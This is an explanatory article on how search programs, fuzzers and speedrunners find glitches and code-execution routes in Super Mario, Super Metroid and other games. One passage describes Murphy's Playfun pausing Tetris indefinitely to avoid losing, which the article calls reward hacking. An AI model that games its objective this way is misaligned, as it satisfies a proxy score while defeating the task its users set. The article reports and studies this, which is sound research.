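After the disproof, the next obstacle was labor. Buchanan explained in Kotaku Australia that a TASer using the usual method of trial and reload might, at every step of the run, replay the same 10 frames at slightly different angles. The Fire Sea plan needed such precision that the players expected the usual method to be very tedious.

So bad_boot began a new program, known as "sim". It is in effect a port of *Super Mario 64*, rebuilt to run directly on a computer, with better ways to edit inputs. Its expected speed was tens of thousands of frames per second, against 30 for the original. The players hoped that the finished Fire Sea run would last less than five minutes, or 9,000 frames, so at 10,000 frames per second the simulator would replay all of it in under a second. A TASer who changed an input near the start could see at once how the change affected the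 rest of the run. For a plan whose last step depends on exactly how much speed the first one stored, this probably matters more than any search.

Running the game faster helps searches too, but less than one might expect. At 30,000 frames per second, a thousand times normal speed, an exhaustive search with all 14 buttons free can look less than one frame further ahead than it could in the same time at normal speed. A person still has to narrow the inputs, as Bobo the King did with input windows.

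The article does not attribute any step of the bully plan to a search. In its account, Kehne had confirmed the squish cancel and the transfer of speed to and from the bully, and ds273, another TASer, had confirmed parts of the platform displacement. Kehne was building the run in the simulator. The players expected the program to make brute force, route planning and editing easier.

A search clearly helped with a different star, Get a Hand, in a clockwork level. ds273 and Buchanan reduced one part of the star to half a press, which took "a ton of brute-forcing" and several float-perfect positions, where Mario's coordinate must be one exact number among those the game can store. Between 2,048 and 4,096, those numbers are 1/4,096 of a unit apart. It seems unlikely that anyone could hit several such positions by adjusting an angle and checking the result.

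Other tools have since made such searches easier to write. One is branpk's *Wafel*, a TASing program for *Super Mario 64* that is not an emulator. A person can move backward and forward through a run without savestates, and a script can set the buttons, advance the game and read any of its variables, which is nearly everything a brute-force search needs.

Programs like these can miss improvements if they count only the frames of game logic, because a real console also slows down when it has too much to draw. The team behind the game's fastest run times the run on the console. IsaacA, one of its members, used five frames to change the camera angle in one level, which avoided eight frames of slowdown. A search set to minimize input frames would have rejected this change.

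### Where the record stands

Nobody seems to have carried out the bully plan in full. Ukikipedia's *Real Time A Button Challenge*, a page on doing the challenge live, lists one press, at the pole in the Fire Sea, for a 70-star run on the Nintendo 64 and marks it "Tied with TAS". The page is undated, but it includes a run from May 2024, so the press remained at least five years after Kehne revived the plan.

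The squish cancel, which bad_boot found as a way to avoid jumping, was also useful elsewhere. In Bowser in the Sky, the last level, Kehne saw that Mario could use one on the axle of a rotating platform to turn backward speed into forward speed and then jump very high. dabs worked this out in practice and saved 149 frames, almost five seconds, in the run that finishes the game as fast as possible. The six other improvements in the same submission saved between half a frame and five frames each.

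Many headlines saying that Mario has finished the game without jumping come from a May 2024 run, but the claim is true only of the Wii Virtual Console version. A player called Marbler completed the run live in 86 hours, 48 minutes and 28 seconds, of which about nine hours involved play. Marbler explained the rounding difference that made this possible in a Kotaku interview carried by Gizmodo Australia. The Fire Sea's platforms move up and down along a sine wave, and the game calculates each new height with many digits, then stores it with fewer. The Nintendo 64 rounds to the nearest number it can store, so the errors roughly cancel. The Wii drops the extra digits, which always moves the result toward zero. Because the platforms are below zero height, they creep upward.

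The platforms rise very slowly. At heights between −2,048 and −4,096, each rounding can move a platform by at most 1/4,096 of a unit. The game runs through about 8.4 million frames in 78 hours, which would raise the platform by at most about 2,000 units, and perhaps half that in practice. After 78 hours, the platforms were high enough for Mario to bypass the pole. The wait would have been about eight days without one more trick. Six hours in, Marbler returned to the console and had Mario touch the lava and land immediately, so that he kept the upward speed for later. Marbler then edged him to the rim of the platform by punching and left for another 72 hours.

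Tools played an unusually small part in Marbler's run. No tool-assisted run of the whole game without A existed before it, because *Super Mario 64* TASers require their runs to play back on a console, and the Wii emulator makes that nearly impossible for long runs. Marbler estimated spending 150 to 200 hours on practice and 50 to 100 on research. One result of the research was a way to improve the odds of a throw in the last level, where an enemy called Chuckya has to toss Mario in the right direction. The chance is normally 1 in 32. But an enemy close to the edge of the map spends 15 frames turning back before it does anything else, and Marbler used this to raise the chance to 18 in 32.

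In a later GamesRadar report, *The most infamous challenge in Mario speedrunning has a new strat*, Dustin Bailey described a method that cuts one level, Lethal Lava Land, from 26 hours to 59 seconds. TASers could already collect the star involved, Elevator Tour in the Volcano, without pressing A, so the method saves time but doesn't reduce the number of presses. It also doesn't solve the Fire Sea, though the report could be mistaken for a solution.

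The old method used a bully as a battery, which shows that this part of the Fire Sea plan works. Gamepur's *Super Mario 64 0xA press challenge returns, tortures Bully enemy* gives the charging time as 21 hours. It took that long because Mario had to reach a parallel universe, one of Kehne's discoveries. When the game looks for ground under Mario, it uses a copy of his position that wraps around every 65,536 units, so invisible copies of the level's floors repeat at that distance in every direction. Mario can travel through the copies and come back somewhere else in the real level. The game checks for ground every quarter-frame, so the simplest way to travel between copies is to move 65,536 units per quarter-frame, or 262,144 per frame.

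In the new method, Mario bounces off a bully that has got stuck in a particular wall, flies into a pole, and then bounces up a series of lava waterfalls to the star. A player called supermarble94 demonstrated it after years of theorizing by the community. Bailey does not mention a search program. The new method is about 1,600 times faster than the old one. Refining the old method could not have come close to this, because most of its 26 hours went into charging the bully.

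### Searching for a way up the house

The best-documented success of brute force in *Super Mario 64* comes from the flying-carpet level, Rainbow Ride. One star sits on top of a house, and players normally reach it by a slow carpet ride. TASers had known since 2015 that Mario could climb the outside of the house instead, a trick called carpetless. In one version, he jumps out of a window and does two glitchy wall kicks, which work at angles where a wall kick would normally fail. Players considered this version impossible for a human, according to GamesRadar's *Super Mario 64 speedrunners find the biggest time save in 20 years*.

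In 2023 the programmer Krithalith wrote a program that ran millions of simulations of Mario trying to get from the windowsill to the top of the house. One simulation produced a path that people could follow, as Push to Talk's *Meet the Fastest Gamer Alive* recounts. The player pushes the stick in certain directions and pauses the game several times while Mario is in the air. Within weeks the speedrunner Suigi did the trick 11 times in a row. GamesRadar conservatively estimated that it saves 45 seconds. In 2024 Suigi beat the live 120-star record by 29 seconds in a run that used the trick.

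Krithalith's program did not discover carpetless. It found a version of it that a person can perform, which live speedrunners had wanted for years and could not work out by hand. eXputer's *Super Mario 64 Speedrunners Have Figured Out How To Do Carpetless Trick* adds a telling detail, which is that the new setup uses only the cardinal directions of the stick. A rule like this is a cheap stand-in for human judgment about what is playable, the thing that a search for a live Mother Brain sequence also needed. It would shrink the search enormously as well. With 65,536 stick positions, 10 frames allow about $10^{48}$ sequences. With four directions and a stick at rest, they allow

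$$5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625,$$

which is within reach of a program that runs millions of simulations. Whether Krithalith imposed the rule from the start or noticed it in the results is not clear from these accounts.

Scattershot, the search program that NobodyNada mentioned, is better known but less well documented. On the TASVideos forum, Alyosha, who writes emulators, was amazed to hear of a bot that could optimize *Super Mario 64*. RSw replied that the bot had that day "absolutely rolled TASers in Whomp's Fortress", an early level of the game, and linked a video. RSw, who later helped make the 120-star run described below, was in a good position to know. But the post includes no times and no explanation of how the program chooses what to try or what its user has to tell it, so it doesn't show how much of the result came from the program and how much from the people who set it up.

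The claim is easy to believe for this level at least, because there is little time left to gain by other means. In 2026 a large team finished the first new tool-assisted 120-star run in 14 years. It takes 1:14:04, more than seven minutes less than the previous run. The notes on TASVideos list both runs' times for every star, and in Whomp's Fortress four of the six stars improved by half a second or less. The stars that improved most tend to be those for which the notes name a particular trick.

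| Star | 2012 run | 2026 run | Trick named in the notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red coins and 100 coins in Snowman's Land | 71.03 s | 41.83 s | Duplicating an enemy about 30 times for its coins |
| The Big House in the Sky (Rainbow Ride) | 39.43 s | 20.90 s | Parallel universes in place of the carpet |
| Wing Mario Over the Rainbow | 51.93 s | 37.07 s | Flying to the top without the cannon |
| Shoot Into the Wild Blue (Whomp's Fortress) | 7.87 s | 7.37 s | None |
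| Fall Onto the Caged Island (Whomp's Fortress) | 9.20 s | 8.80 s | None |

Saving half a second on an eight-second star is the sort of improvement one would expect from trying many small variations on a known route, and a fast program should be better at that than a person with a savestate. Alexpalix1, who submitted the run, thanks the makers of several tools but does not say which stars a program optimized, so it is unknown how much of these gains came from Scattershot or similar programs. None of the accounts credits a search with finding a new glitch. People found the squish cancel and parallel universes by studying how the game works, and carpetless was already eight years old when Krithalith's program found a playable version.

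The 2026 run does not use that version. On the star where Krithalith's search greatly helped live players, the TASers do backward long jumps on the carpet itself to build up enough speed to reach a parallel universe, and they get to the star in about half the 2012 time. They call the trick "carpetlessless".

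## Code execution glitches that began with something odd

Some *Super Metroid* runs skip Mother Brain through arbitrary code execution, a glitch that makes a game run the player's data as program code. In the cases below, people found such glitches by investigating a crash or slowdown that was useless at the time.

### How a game comes to run the player's code

A program for the Nintendo Entertainment System (NES) is a long row of bytes. The processor keeps a number called the program counter, which is the address of the next byte to read. It reads a byte as an instruction, carries it out and moves the counter forward, hundreds of thousands of times a second. Programmers write bytes in hexadecimal (base 16), often with 0x in front. The bytes A9 80, for instance, make the processor load the number 128. Some instructions move the counter to another part of the program, such as the routine for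 collecting a coin.

Mario's position and his number of coins are bytes too. If the program counter points to them, the processor executes them as instructions. OnehundredthCoin, who has made several such runs, writes in notes on TASVideos that a player needs a glitch that moves the counter into working memory, control over the bytes it reaches there, enough knowledge of machine code to choose them, and a goal.

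A bad list lookup often sends the program counter to the wrong address. A game typically keeps a list of addresses, one for the routine of each kind of enemy, and looks up the right one by the enemy's number. If the list has 50 entries and a glitch produces an enemy with the number 132, the game reads far past the end of the list, treats the bytes there as an address, and jumps to it. This usually crashes the game.

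### A crash in the last level

On 13 March 2025, a player called LuigiSidekick posted clips from a casual playthrough of the Japanese *Super Mario Bros. 2*, known elsewhere as *The Lost Levels*. In one of them, Mario falls into the lava of the last level, 8-4, while touching a castle wall, and the game crashes. According to GamesRadar+'s *Super Mario Bros 2 player crashes the game* (2025), Nintendo's emulator for the Switch showed an error message and returned to its menu. Nobody investigated the crash until 28 March, when a player called Simplistic6502 came across the post on a chat server for NES programmers and looked into the cause. alexyweb explains the cause in *Submission #9613* (2025).

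The game has six slots for enemies and similar objects. A long firebar, a rotating chain of fireballs, needs two of them, and so does Bowser, the villain of the series. If only one slot is free, the routine that looks for the other runs past the end of the list until it finds a zero byte, and writes there. The first time, it writes to an unused byte just past the end, which does no harm. But that byte is no longer zero, so the next time the routine continues into the next list, which records what kind of enemy each slot holds. If that list contains a green Koopa Troopa, a turtle whose kind is number 0, the routine changes the number to one that no real enemy has.

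With the number 132, the program counter jumps to address 0x0747 in working memory. The game records the buttons held on the two controllers at 0x074A and 0x074B, only three bytes further on. A programmer called threecreepio found a way across the gap:

1. At first the byte at 0x0747 is zero, and the counter passes over controller 1's byte and lands on controller 2's. The player holds B and Select on that controller, which makes the byte 0x60, an instruction to return to the normal program. This prevents the crash.
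2. Mario takes damage, which changes the byte at 0x0747 to 0xFE. That is an instruction three bytes long, so the counter now lands exactly on controller 1's byte.
3. The player presses B, Select, Up and Down on controller 1 and A, Up, Down and Right on controller 2. Together these spell "jump to the address stored at 0x008D".
4. The two bytes stored there are the horizontal positions of Mario's two fireballs. If the fireballs are at 129 and 170, they form the address 0xAA81, inside the routine for touching the axe that ends a castle. The ending starts.

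Kosmic, a leading *Super Mario Bros.* speedrunner, posted a clip of the warp on 29 March, and on 1 April alexyweb submitted a complete tool-assisted run of 7:44.818. The submission came four days after someone who understood the crash saw it.

The glitch saves little time because 8-4 is the only known place where it works. HappyLee (2026), in *Submission #10211*, reports that a version nine frames faster saves 19.25 seconds over the best tool-assisted run without the glitch. *Mario's Next ACE*, an article on speedrun.com, reported that the speedrunner Niftski had done the trick in a real run and beaten his own record by more than 12 seconds. GamesRadar+ had thought it likely too difficult for a live player.

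### The original game, a year later

The original *Super Mario Bros.* contains the same faulty routine, but alexyweb explained in notes from April 2025 that no level in it lets a glitched enemy appear, and that the cartridge version would probably crash even if one did. In a June 2024 run listed in TASVideos' *Publication History of Super Mario Bros*, OnehundredthCoin did execute code on the cartridge version, but only after preparing the console's memory with *Super Mario Bros. 3* and swapping cartridges.

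threecreepio was also confident that it was impossible without a swap, and set out to check. The version to try was the one for the Famicom Disk System, a floppy-disk add-on sold in Japan, for two reasons. The instruction that freezes the cartridge version is harmless there. And its "minus world", a glitched underwater level numbered −1, reads part of the game's own program as a list of enemies, so it has a great many of them, including several Bowsers.

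From April to October 2025, threecreepio tried every combination of enemies that the level would produce, and none worked. Mario can't stomp on enemies underwater, and enemies don't turn around when they collide, so threecreepio couldn't steer one into the last free slot. At the end of the year, threecreepio asked others for help. While reviewing the failures, threecreepio and Kosmic returned to the level's only Goomba, a small walking enemy. They would have the glitch if it could walk to the right. Then threecreepio remembered that Goombas become Buzzy Beetles after a player has finished the game once, and that a Buzzy Beetle turns to face the player when it lands. This one falls from high up, so if the player stands on the right, it walks over to Bowser and fills the slot.

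A search from a first-playthrough savestate in that level would not have found this, because no Buzzy Beetle appears there until the player finishes the game and returns.

The level contains Koopa Troopas, but none appears in time for the faulty routine to overwrite it, so the routine runs on to the byte that records whether the player is standing, jumping or climbing. Simplistic6502 noticed that a value of 132 in this byte sends the program counter to 0x2060. That address belongs to the graphics chip, and what the processor reads there depends on what the chip is drawing at that instant. threecreepio doubted that anyone could use this. But OnehundredthCoin, who had recently written a test of how those reads behave, worked out that the processor would read the height of a nearby Blooper, a squid, three times in a row. The player could therefore run one instruction, as long as its three bytes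 were identical.

There are only 256 such instructions, and OnehundredthCoin saved the state just before the jump and had a program try each one. About 20 changed memory in a place that might matter, and threecreepio checked those against a disassembly, a readable listing of the game's code, to see what each change would do.

Most of the changes were useless. One broke the routine that scrolls the screen and sent the program counter through working memory to within 20 bytes of a place where the game stores controller inputs, but it could not get past the remaining bytes. Simplistic6502 then pointed out that playing as Luigi, the second player's character, would shift some of the changes by one byte. This added one new possibility, altering the routine for power-ups. With that change, whenever a mushroom finishes rising out of its block, the processor returns to the wrong address, 22 bytes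 before the controller inputs, and can run through to them. threecreepio had code execution under control 15 minutes after first testing the change.

The change alters the program itself, which is possible because a disk game runs from writable memory. The player then resets the console, starts in world 3-1, hits a block containing a power-up, and enters 12 instructions through the controllers, one per frame. These set the world to 8 and start the ending. Simplistic6502 designed the sequence. HappyLee shortened it by two frames and redid the movement through the minus world.

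HotHardware's *New Super Mario Bros Ace Trick Discovered After 40 Years* reports that the route takes 5 minutes 15 seconds, about 30 seconds slower than the live record. The gap is probably nearer 20 seconds, since the record already stood at 4:54 in 2023. Kotaku also describes the route as slower than finishing the game normally. In Time Extension's *It's A Glitch That Makes Anything Possible* (2026), Kosmic says it is more about achievement than speed, and adds that players can now reach any level they want. threecreepio partly credits "a total inability to sensibly value one's own time".

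The same inputs also don't always produce the same result in this run. The processor and the graphics chip run on separate clocks, which line up in one of four ways, effectively at random, when the console powers on. In one of these alignments, the processor reads a different value at the crucial moment. OnehundredthCoin lists several other sources of variation, and the trick doesn't work at all on consoles with early versions of the graphics chip. Kosmic got the whole run to play back on real hardware at least three times, but not every time.

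### A slowdown in Super Metroid

In April 2023, Sniq and NobodyNada, who also wrote the Mother Brain search, submitted a *Super Metroid* run of 6:12.75, about 30 seconds faster than the previous one of its kind. In *Submission #8214*, Sniq (2023) traces the run to two oddities that players had known about for years.

One is a bug in the animation system. Samus is always in one of about 200 poses, each with its own animation and its own rules for changing to another pose. If her landing animation ends, the player presses jump, and the recoil from an injury runs out, all on the same frame, the three pose changes cancel one another out. Samus stays in a landing pose whose animation is already over, and the game reads on into the animation instructions of the next pose. Players could do a few amusing things with this, such as rolling into a ball without the required item, but nobody saw a use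 for it in a speedrun.

The other is sprite lag. The pose bug can make the game try to draw an image that does not exist, so it reads some temporary memory as a list of picture parts. That list can have tens of thousands of entries, which slows the game down greatly. Players had also seen this in live runs, when a trick in the Mother Brain fight went wrong, and thought it only slowed the game down.

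Sniq found the pose bug and a crash that sprite lag can cause. NobodyNada worked out how the crash happens. The drawing routine has a small arithmetic error that can advance a pointer by 5 instead of 4. Another routine uses the pointer to calculate where to jump, and if the pointer is not a multiple of 4, the jump lands in the middle of an instruction. The processor usually recovers after a few nonsense instructions, but with certain numbers of picture parts on screen, the program counter ends up at an address where there is no memory.

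NobodyNada then had to steer execution to the controller inputs. The timing has to be exact, and at least four of the five beetoms, small jumping enemies, have to be in the air on the frame of the crash because the processor takes longer to handle airborne ones. On the last frame, the player's button inputs form eight bytes of code that start the ending.

Sniq and NobodyNada don't mention a search program. They describe a lot of trial and error and thank PJBoy, who had made a full disassembly of the game. A script seems well suited to finding the timing, since they knew which conditions to vary and could tell how far the counter got each time, and they may have used one without saying so. They had reason to want one, because when Sniq went back to add some entertainment to an early boss fight, the change altered a single value in memory and they had to redo the whole setup.

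### Glitches as software weaknesses

*Super Mario in the Pernicious Kingdoms* (Forward, Limmer and colleagues, 2024) examines how game glitches relate to bugs in other software. It matches 237 glitches in four Mario games, taken from a fan wiki, to the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard catalog of the programming mistakes behind software bugs. It then groups the results under an older scheme called the Seven Pernicious Kingdoms, which has eight groups despite its name. The table shows each group's share of the glitches, leaving out one group with a single glitch and two with none.

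| Group | *Super Mario Bros.* | *Super Mario 64* | All four games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time and state (things happen in the wrong order, or leftovers remain) | 28% | 54% | 45% |
| Errors (the game mishandles an unusual situation) | 12% | 22% | 19% |
| Input validation and representation (numbers too large, reads past the end of a list) | 50% | 5% | 18% |
| Code quality | 6% | 4% | 9% |
| Environment (mostly badly placed walls and edges) | 3% | 14% | 8% |

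The wall jump in *Super Mario Bros.* falls under time and state, because the game handles the jump before it corrects Mario's position in the wall. Forward and colleagues attribute the shift between the two games to more experienced programmers, better programming languages, and far more complex games.

Seven kinds of glitch had no match in the catalog. One is the "entity limit", where a game tries to load more objects than it has room for. They found nine of these, and their examples are mild, such as a plant that turns invisible. They compare this kind of glitch to memory management bugs in ordinary programs. The crash in *Super Mario Bros. 2*, a year later, also begins with full slots and ends with the player running code, which suggests that the comparison was a good one.

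The classification is limited because Forward and colleagues judged causes mostly from what happens on screen rather than from the game's code, and because the wiki lists only glitches that somebody thought worth recording.

Forward and colleagues also remark that speedrunners do not typically use fuzzing or symbolic execution. (Symbolic execution solves for inputs that would make a program reach a given point in its code.) Instead, glitch hunters take games apart, try to reproduce isolated reports, or repeat the same actions over and over in case something goes wrong. Players speculated about one trick in *The Legend of Zelda: The Wind Waker* for years before someone did it by accident, and it took years more to do it again. This description of glitch hunting is an impression, not a survey result, but it fits all three discoveries above.

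### What a search would have thrown away

A search that minimizes the number of frames before the ending gives an attempt that crashes the worst possible score, the same as an attempt in which Mario walks into a pit. LuigiSidekick's Mario was dying in lava when the game crashed, so a search that discards attempts when the character dies might not have reached the crash. Sprite lag would also have scored poorly, because it makes the run slower.

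A program that counts frames would immediately report an oddity that leads straight to the end credits. A speedrunner of *Super Mario Bros. 3* found one by accident around March 2014, after pressing a wrong key while the emulator was running slowly. The player apologized on the TASVideos forum for not having recorded the inputs and offered a savestate.

The warp in *Super Mario Bros. 2* is much harder to hit by luck. Even with the slots already full and the damage already taken, four bytes have to be right at the same moment, two from the controllers and two from the fireballs. If each could take any value, there would be

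$$256^4 = 4{,}294{,}967{,}296$$

combinations. At ten attempts a second, the speed of Bobo the King's script, trying them all would take nearly 14 years. Other combinations might also lead to the ending, so this is too pessimistic, but the bigger difficulty is that an attempt with three correct bytes crashes just like an attempt with none. The search has nothing to climb.

An objective that would have kept the crash is easy to state. Let $C$ be the set of addresses that hold the game's program, and let $p_i$ be the value of the program counter at the $i$-th instruction. The search should save every input list for which

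$$p_i \notin C \quad \text{for some } i.$$

Both Mario glitches and the *Super Metroid* one meet this condition, and someone could write it without having any of the tricks in mind. It resembles Potato Stomper's suggestion of a bot that reports anything unusual at the flagpole, but uses one description of "normal" for the whole game. Fuzzers are similar in that they save inputs that cause crashes. A stricter check could report any write past the end of the slot list. It would have caught the firebar's first overflow, which has no visible effect, but somebody would have to know where the list ends.

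The program would still have to reach 8-4 with the right enemies around, and then someone would have to decide which crashes are worth pursuing. The obvious automatic ranking, by how close the program counter comes to the controller inputs, would have favored the wrong crash in the original *Super Mario Bros.* The dead end stopped 20 bytes short, but the route that worked starts 22 bytes away. threecreepio told them apart by reading the code in between.

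## Programs that play whole games by search

A program can save a strange crash in the last level only if it can reach that level. The searches described so far mostly start from a savestate that a person made a second or two before the trick. Since 2013, several programmers have built searches that start at the beginning of a level or a whole game and try to reach the end. People still have to supply something, even if it is only a minute of their own play, and what they supply largely determines where the search gets stuck.

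### An objective learned from a minute of play

Learnfun and Playfun, a pair of programs for playing Nintendo Entertainment System games, require the least human input. Murphy (2013) presented them in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings*, which appeared in a joke conference's proceedings on April Fools' Day with a disclaimer that the work was real.

A person first plays the game briefly while an emulator records the inputs. Murphy's recording of *Super Mario Bros.* is about 4,000 frames long, a little over a minute, and reaches the second level. Learnfun replays it and reads the console's 2,048 bytes of working memory on every frame, ignoring picture and sound. Murphy assumes that winning always appears in memory as a value going up, such as the score, the level number or Mario's position.

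A single byte is rarely enough. World 2-1 comes after World 1-4, so the level number falls when the world number rises. Learnfun therefore compares two memories the way a dictionary compares two words. It goes through a list of addresses $L_1, \dots, L_k$ in order, and the first address where the memories differ decides which is lower:

$$M <_L M' \iff M[L_i] = M'[L_i] \text{ for all } i < p \text{ and } M[L_p] < M'[L_p], \text{ for some } p.$$

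With the world first and the level second, 2-1 correctly counts as higher than 1-4.

Learnfun starts with an empty list and adds addresses at random, accepting one only if it breaks at least one tie and the ordering still never goes down during the recording. The list is finished when no address qualifies. Some lists are useless (one might consist of a byte of the score that rises only once), so Learnfun makes many. Some cover the whole recording and others a tenth of it. Others use only every 100th, 250th or 1,000th frame, which skips over brief setbacks, as when Mario steps back to get around an obstacle.

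Each ordering then gets a weight. Learnfun ranks all the values that the ordering took during the recording on a scale from 0 to 1, and subtracts the rank at the start from the rank at the end:

$$w_L = \mathrm{VF}_L(M_{\text{end}}) - \mathrm{VF}_L(M_{\text{start}}).$$

An ordering that ends lower than it began gets a weight of zero. The weighted orderings together are the objective.

Playfun plays the game. Murphy first had it try all 256 button combinations on each frame and keep the one that scored best, but Mario twitched on the spot, because one frame of input rarely changes anything by the next frame. So Playfun takes its inputs from the recording too, in chunks of 10 frames. A 4,000-frame recording contains at most 400 different chunks, whereas there are $2^{80}$, or about $10^{24}$, possible 10-frame input sequences.

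Choosing the best next chunk was still too shortsighted. When Mario is running at a Goomba, his death may already be unavoidable although nothing in memory shows it. Playfun therefore keeps 40 "futures", random strings of chunks between 50 and 800 frames long. At each step it takes the first 10 frames of each future as a candidate move, plays all 40 futures after each one, and commits to the candidate with the best results. It counts only the futures that go well, because it can replay an input list exactly and so avoid the bad ones. It then replaces the worst futures with new ones, including altered copies of the best. Each step can involve 1,600 continuations, and an hour of computing on a fast desktop machine produced about 16 seconds of play.

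### The coin ledge and the pause button

Playfun always finished the first level. In the second, a ledge with four coins leads to a dead end. Coins raise the score, so Mario jumped up to get them and then pushed against the wall until time ran out. Murphy spent about six weekends and thousands of hours of processor time on this problem. He added a routine that went back a few hundred frames and tried alternatives to what Mario had done, but it didn't help.

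The actual cause was an error in Learnfun that Murphy noticed while writing the paper. The program treated the starting rank of every ordering as zero, so an ordering that began high and then declined could still get a good weight. After Murphy corrected this, Mario collected the coins, jumped back down and finished the level, then jumped into the first pit of the next one. Murphy's explanation is that death sent Mario back by only one screen and the objective did not include the number of lives.

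The search used a glitch, though Murphy had not asked for any. Mario bounces off one Goomba and flies up toward the feet of another, which should kill him. But the game counts any contact as a stomp if Mario is moving downward, even when the enemy is above him. His jump peaks just before they touch, so he is falling and survives, and the second bounce takes him to a platform he could not otherwise have reached. A TASer would value this trick, and nothing in the recording had suggested it.

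Playfun did much worse at *Tetris*. Placing a piece earns a few points, so it piled the pieces up quickly and completed no lines. Just before the piece that would have ended the game, it paused and never resumed. It could press Start, which pauses the game, because Murphy had needed that button to get through the menus. This is a clear case of reward hacking, although pausing isn't a glitch. The objective was a proxy for winning, and the program scored best by never finishing.

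Playfun's habit of pausing was useful in *Bubble Bobble*, where a small dinosaur traps monsters in bubbles. On the last life, Playfun paused for about a thousand frames while it searched possible futures, until it happened on a good one. It then unpaused and killed three monsters in quick succession. Murphy thinks paused frames look like modest progress because a few values, such as the position in the music, keep rising. A TASer would lose about 17 seconds to such a pause.

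### One line from a person

Fuzzers for ordinary software are built to reach new code. AFL, a widely used fuzzer, records which blocks of code run after which others and keeps an input if it produces a new transition. This works badly for games. The same code moves Mario at the start of a level and at the end, so a fuzzer that tracks only the code detects nothing new as he advances.

*Ijon* (Aschermann, Schumilo and colleagues, 2020) lets a person point out what the fuzzer is missing by adding an annotation, usually one line, to the program's source code. The published code, RUB-SysSec's *IJON SPACE EXPLORER*, offers several kinds. `IJON_SET(x)` makes the fuzzer treat each new value of `x` as a discovery, and `IJON_MAX(x)` makes it keep inputs that raise `x`. Another version keeps a separate maximum for each value of a second variable. For *Super Mario Bros.*, the annotation makes the fuzzer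 keep the inputs that take Mario farthest right at each height. This should help with places like the coin ledge, because an input that puts Mario on the ledge does not replace one that leaves him on the ground below.

In *SandPuppy*, Paliath, Trickel and colleagues compare IJON's results on the game's 32 levels with those of plain AFL and their own fuzzer, with three runs on each level. AFL and SandPuppy had up to 200 hours per level.

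| Fuzzer | What a person adds for this game | Levels solved at least once | Levels solved in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFL | Nothing | 4 | 0 |
| IJON | One line | 28 | 26 |
| SandPuppy | Nothing | 30 | 28 |

Adding one line raised the number of levels the fuzzer solved from four to 28. All four levels that AFL solved are castles, the last levels of their worlds. IJON failed on level 4-4, where SandPuppy also kept running into a dead end.

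SandPuppy writes the line automatically. It fuzzes the program for an hour and records how every integer variable changes. It then discards constants and yes-or-no values, and looks for counters and for pairs of variables that change close together in the code. In *Super Mario Bros.* it found Mario's coordinates, which Aschermann and colleagues had picked by hand. The program therefore does part of the third of the six jobs, writing the objective, although people had already worked out that maximizing one coordinate for each value of the other is a good way to explore a level.

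### The level that was supposed to be impossible

Neither IJON nor SandPuppy finished World 2-1, though SandPuppy got 94 percent of the way. Paliath and colleagues blame the version of the game that Aschermann and colleagues prepared for fuzzing, in which Mario cannot use a spring needed to finish the level. Aschermann and colleagues had suspected that the level might be impossible.

*Nyx-Net* (2021) describes a fuzzer for network software and repeats IJON's *Mario* experiment to test its speed. The fuzzer regularly finishes level 2-1 with a wall jump, the same glitch used in Bobo the King's script, where a person had to choose the wall and describe the pattern of buttons. IJON had also wall-jumped occasionally to escape pits. Nobody had suggested the trick to either program, and in 2-1 it got Mario past an obstacle that people had accidentally made impassable.

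The wall jump is a good example of what such searches can discover. It was already famous among players, but the program found it with no objective except going right. The level also suited the search unusually well, because the missing spring blocked the normal route and a wall jump directly increases the distance travelled.

Speed evidently made the difference. IJON replays the level from the start each time it tries a new input, whereas *Nyx-Net* can take a snapshot just before a difficult jump and retry only the jump. r57shell had suggested the same thing for Bobo the King's script. In its most aggressive setting, *Nyx-Net* solved levels 11 times faster than IJON on average, and up to 30 times faster. With 52 processor cores, it found a way through the first level in under 26 seconds, the time a perfect player needs to play it once. That is up to 23 minutes of processor time, and the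 result doesn't show whether Mario's route was fast.

### Cells

Going right is a poor objective for a game where the player must fetch a key from the left and bring it back. *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game of keys, locked doors and sudden deaths, was for years the standard example of a game that learning agents could not explore. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues worked on the game in *Go-Explore* (2019). They thought that agents fail because they stop returning to promising places, and because the random moves meant to help them explore prevent them from getting back.

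Their program sorts the game's states into cells and keeps an archive with the best route it has found to each one. It then repeats a simple cycle:

1. Pick a cell from the archive, favoring those it has rarely tried.
2. Load the saved state for that cell, without exploring on the way.
3. Press random buttons for a while.
4. Save any new cell, and replace the route to an old one if the new route scores higher or is shorter.

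A neural network then learns to imitate the best routes in a version of the game with random disturbances, so the result does not depend on an exact list of inputs.

The results depend heavily on how the program defines a cell. Without any knowledge of the game, it shrinks the screen to 11 by 8 pixels in eight shades of gray and treats two moments as the same cell if their shrunken images match. This version averaged over 43,000 points in *Montezuma's Revenge*, almost four times the previous best. With domain knowledge, a cell consists of the character's position on a coarse grid, the room, the level and the keys in hand. This version averaged over 650,000 points, and its best run scored nearly 18 million, far above the human record. It also averaged almost 60,000 points in *Pitfall!*, a jungle game on which earlier learning methods had scored no points.

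A short list of what matters in the game produced a fifteenfold gain, which is large for so little information. The list doesn't include routes, which the program finds itself.

The cycle does not separate glitches from ordinary moves, so a glitch that put the character in a new cell would go into the archive. The last stage would probably lose any trick that works only on one exact frame, because the disturbances would spoil the timing. A TASer does not need that stage and could stop at the list of inputs.

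### A company that plays Nintendo games

The most detailed accounts of search programs getting stuck come from Antithesis, a software-testing company that sells the system that plays the games. Its articles end by inviting readers to become customers, though the company denies that the games are a marketing exercise and says its staff learned how to explore complicated software by playing them. The articles are unusually frank about mistakes, which makes them more useful than most company material. But no outsider seems to have repeated the experiments, so the only evidence for the successes is the company's own statements and videos.

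The system works much like Go-Explore's first stage. An engineer chooses some values from the game's memory, and the system sorts game states into buckets by those values. It spends more effort on the buckets it has explored least. From a saved state, it feeds random input to the game and records which buckets it reaches.

For *Super Mario Bros.*, Antithesis gave its system only Mario's horizontal and vertical position and the level he was in. The system finished the game in about 45 minutes on a 2018 workstation processor. Without being asked to, it clipped through walls and found the "minus world", the glitched level that threecreepio later used for code execution. With the same settings, it got most of the way through a fan-made version with much harder levels before getting stuck.

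### The stompers

In *Castlevania* (1986), the vampire hunter Simon Belmont fights his way through Dracula's castle. Antithesis' *What’s the hardest part of the original NES Castlevania?* explains that the engineers grouped game states into buckets by stage number and Simon's position, rounded to squares of 32 pixels. Within each bucket, the system prioritized states with full health and more time left on the clock. This was enough for the first five stages.

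In the sixth, Simon has to run under three stompers, heavy blocks that crash down in turn. A five-year-old could probably do it, according to the article, but the system spent a very long time there without making progress. A map of where Simon had been showed many deaths at the first stomper.

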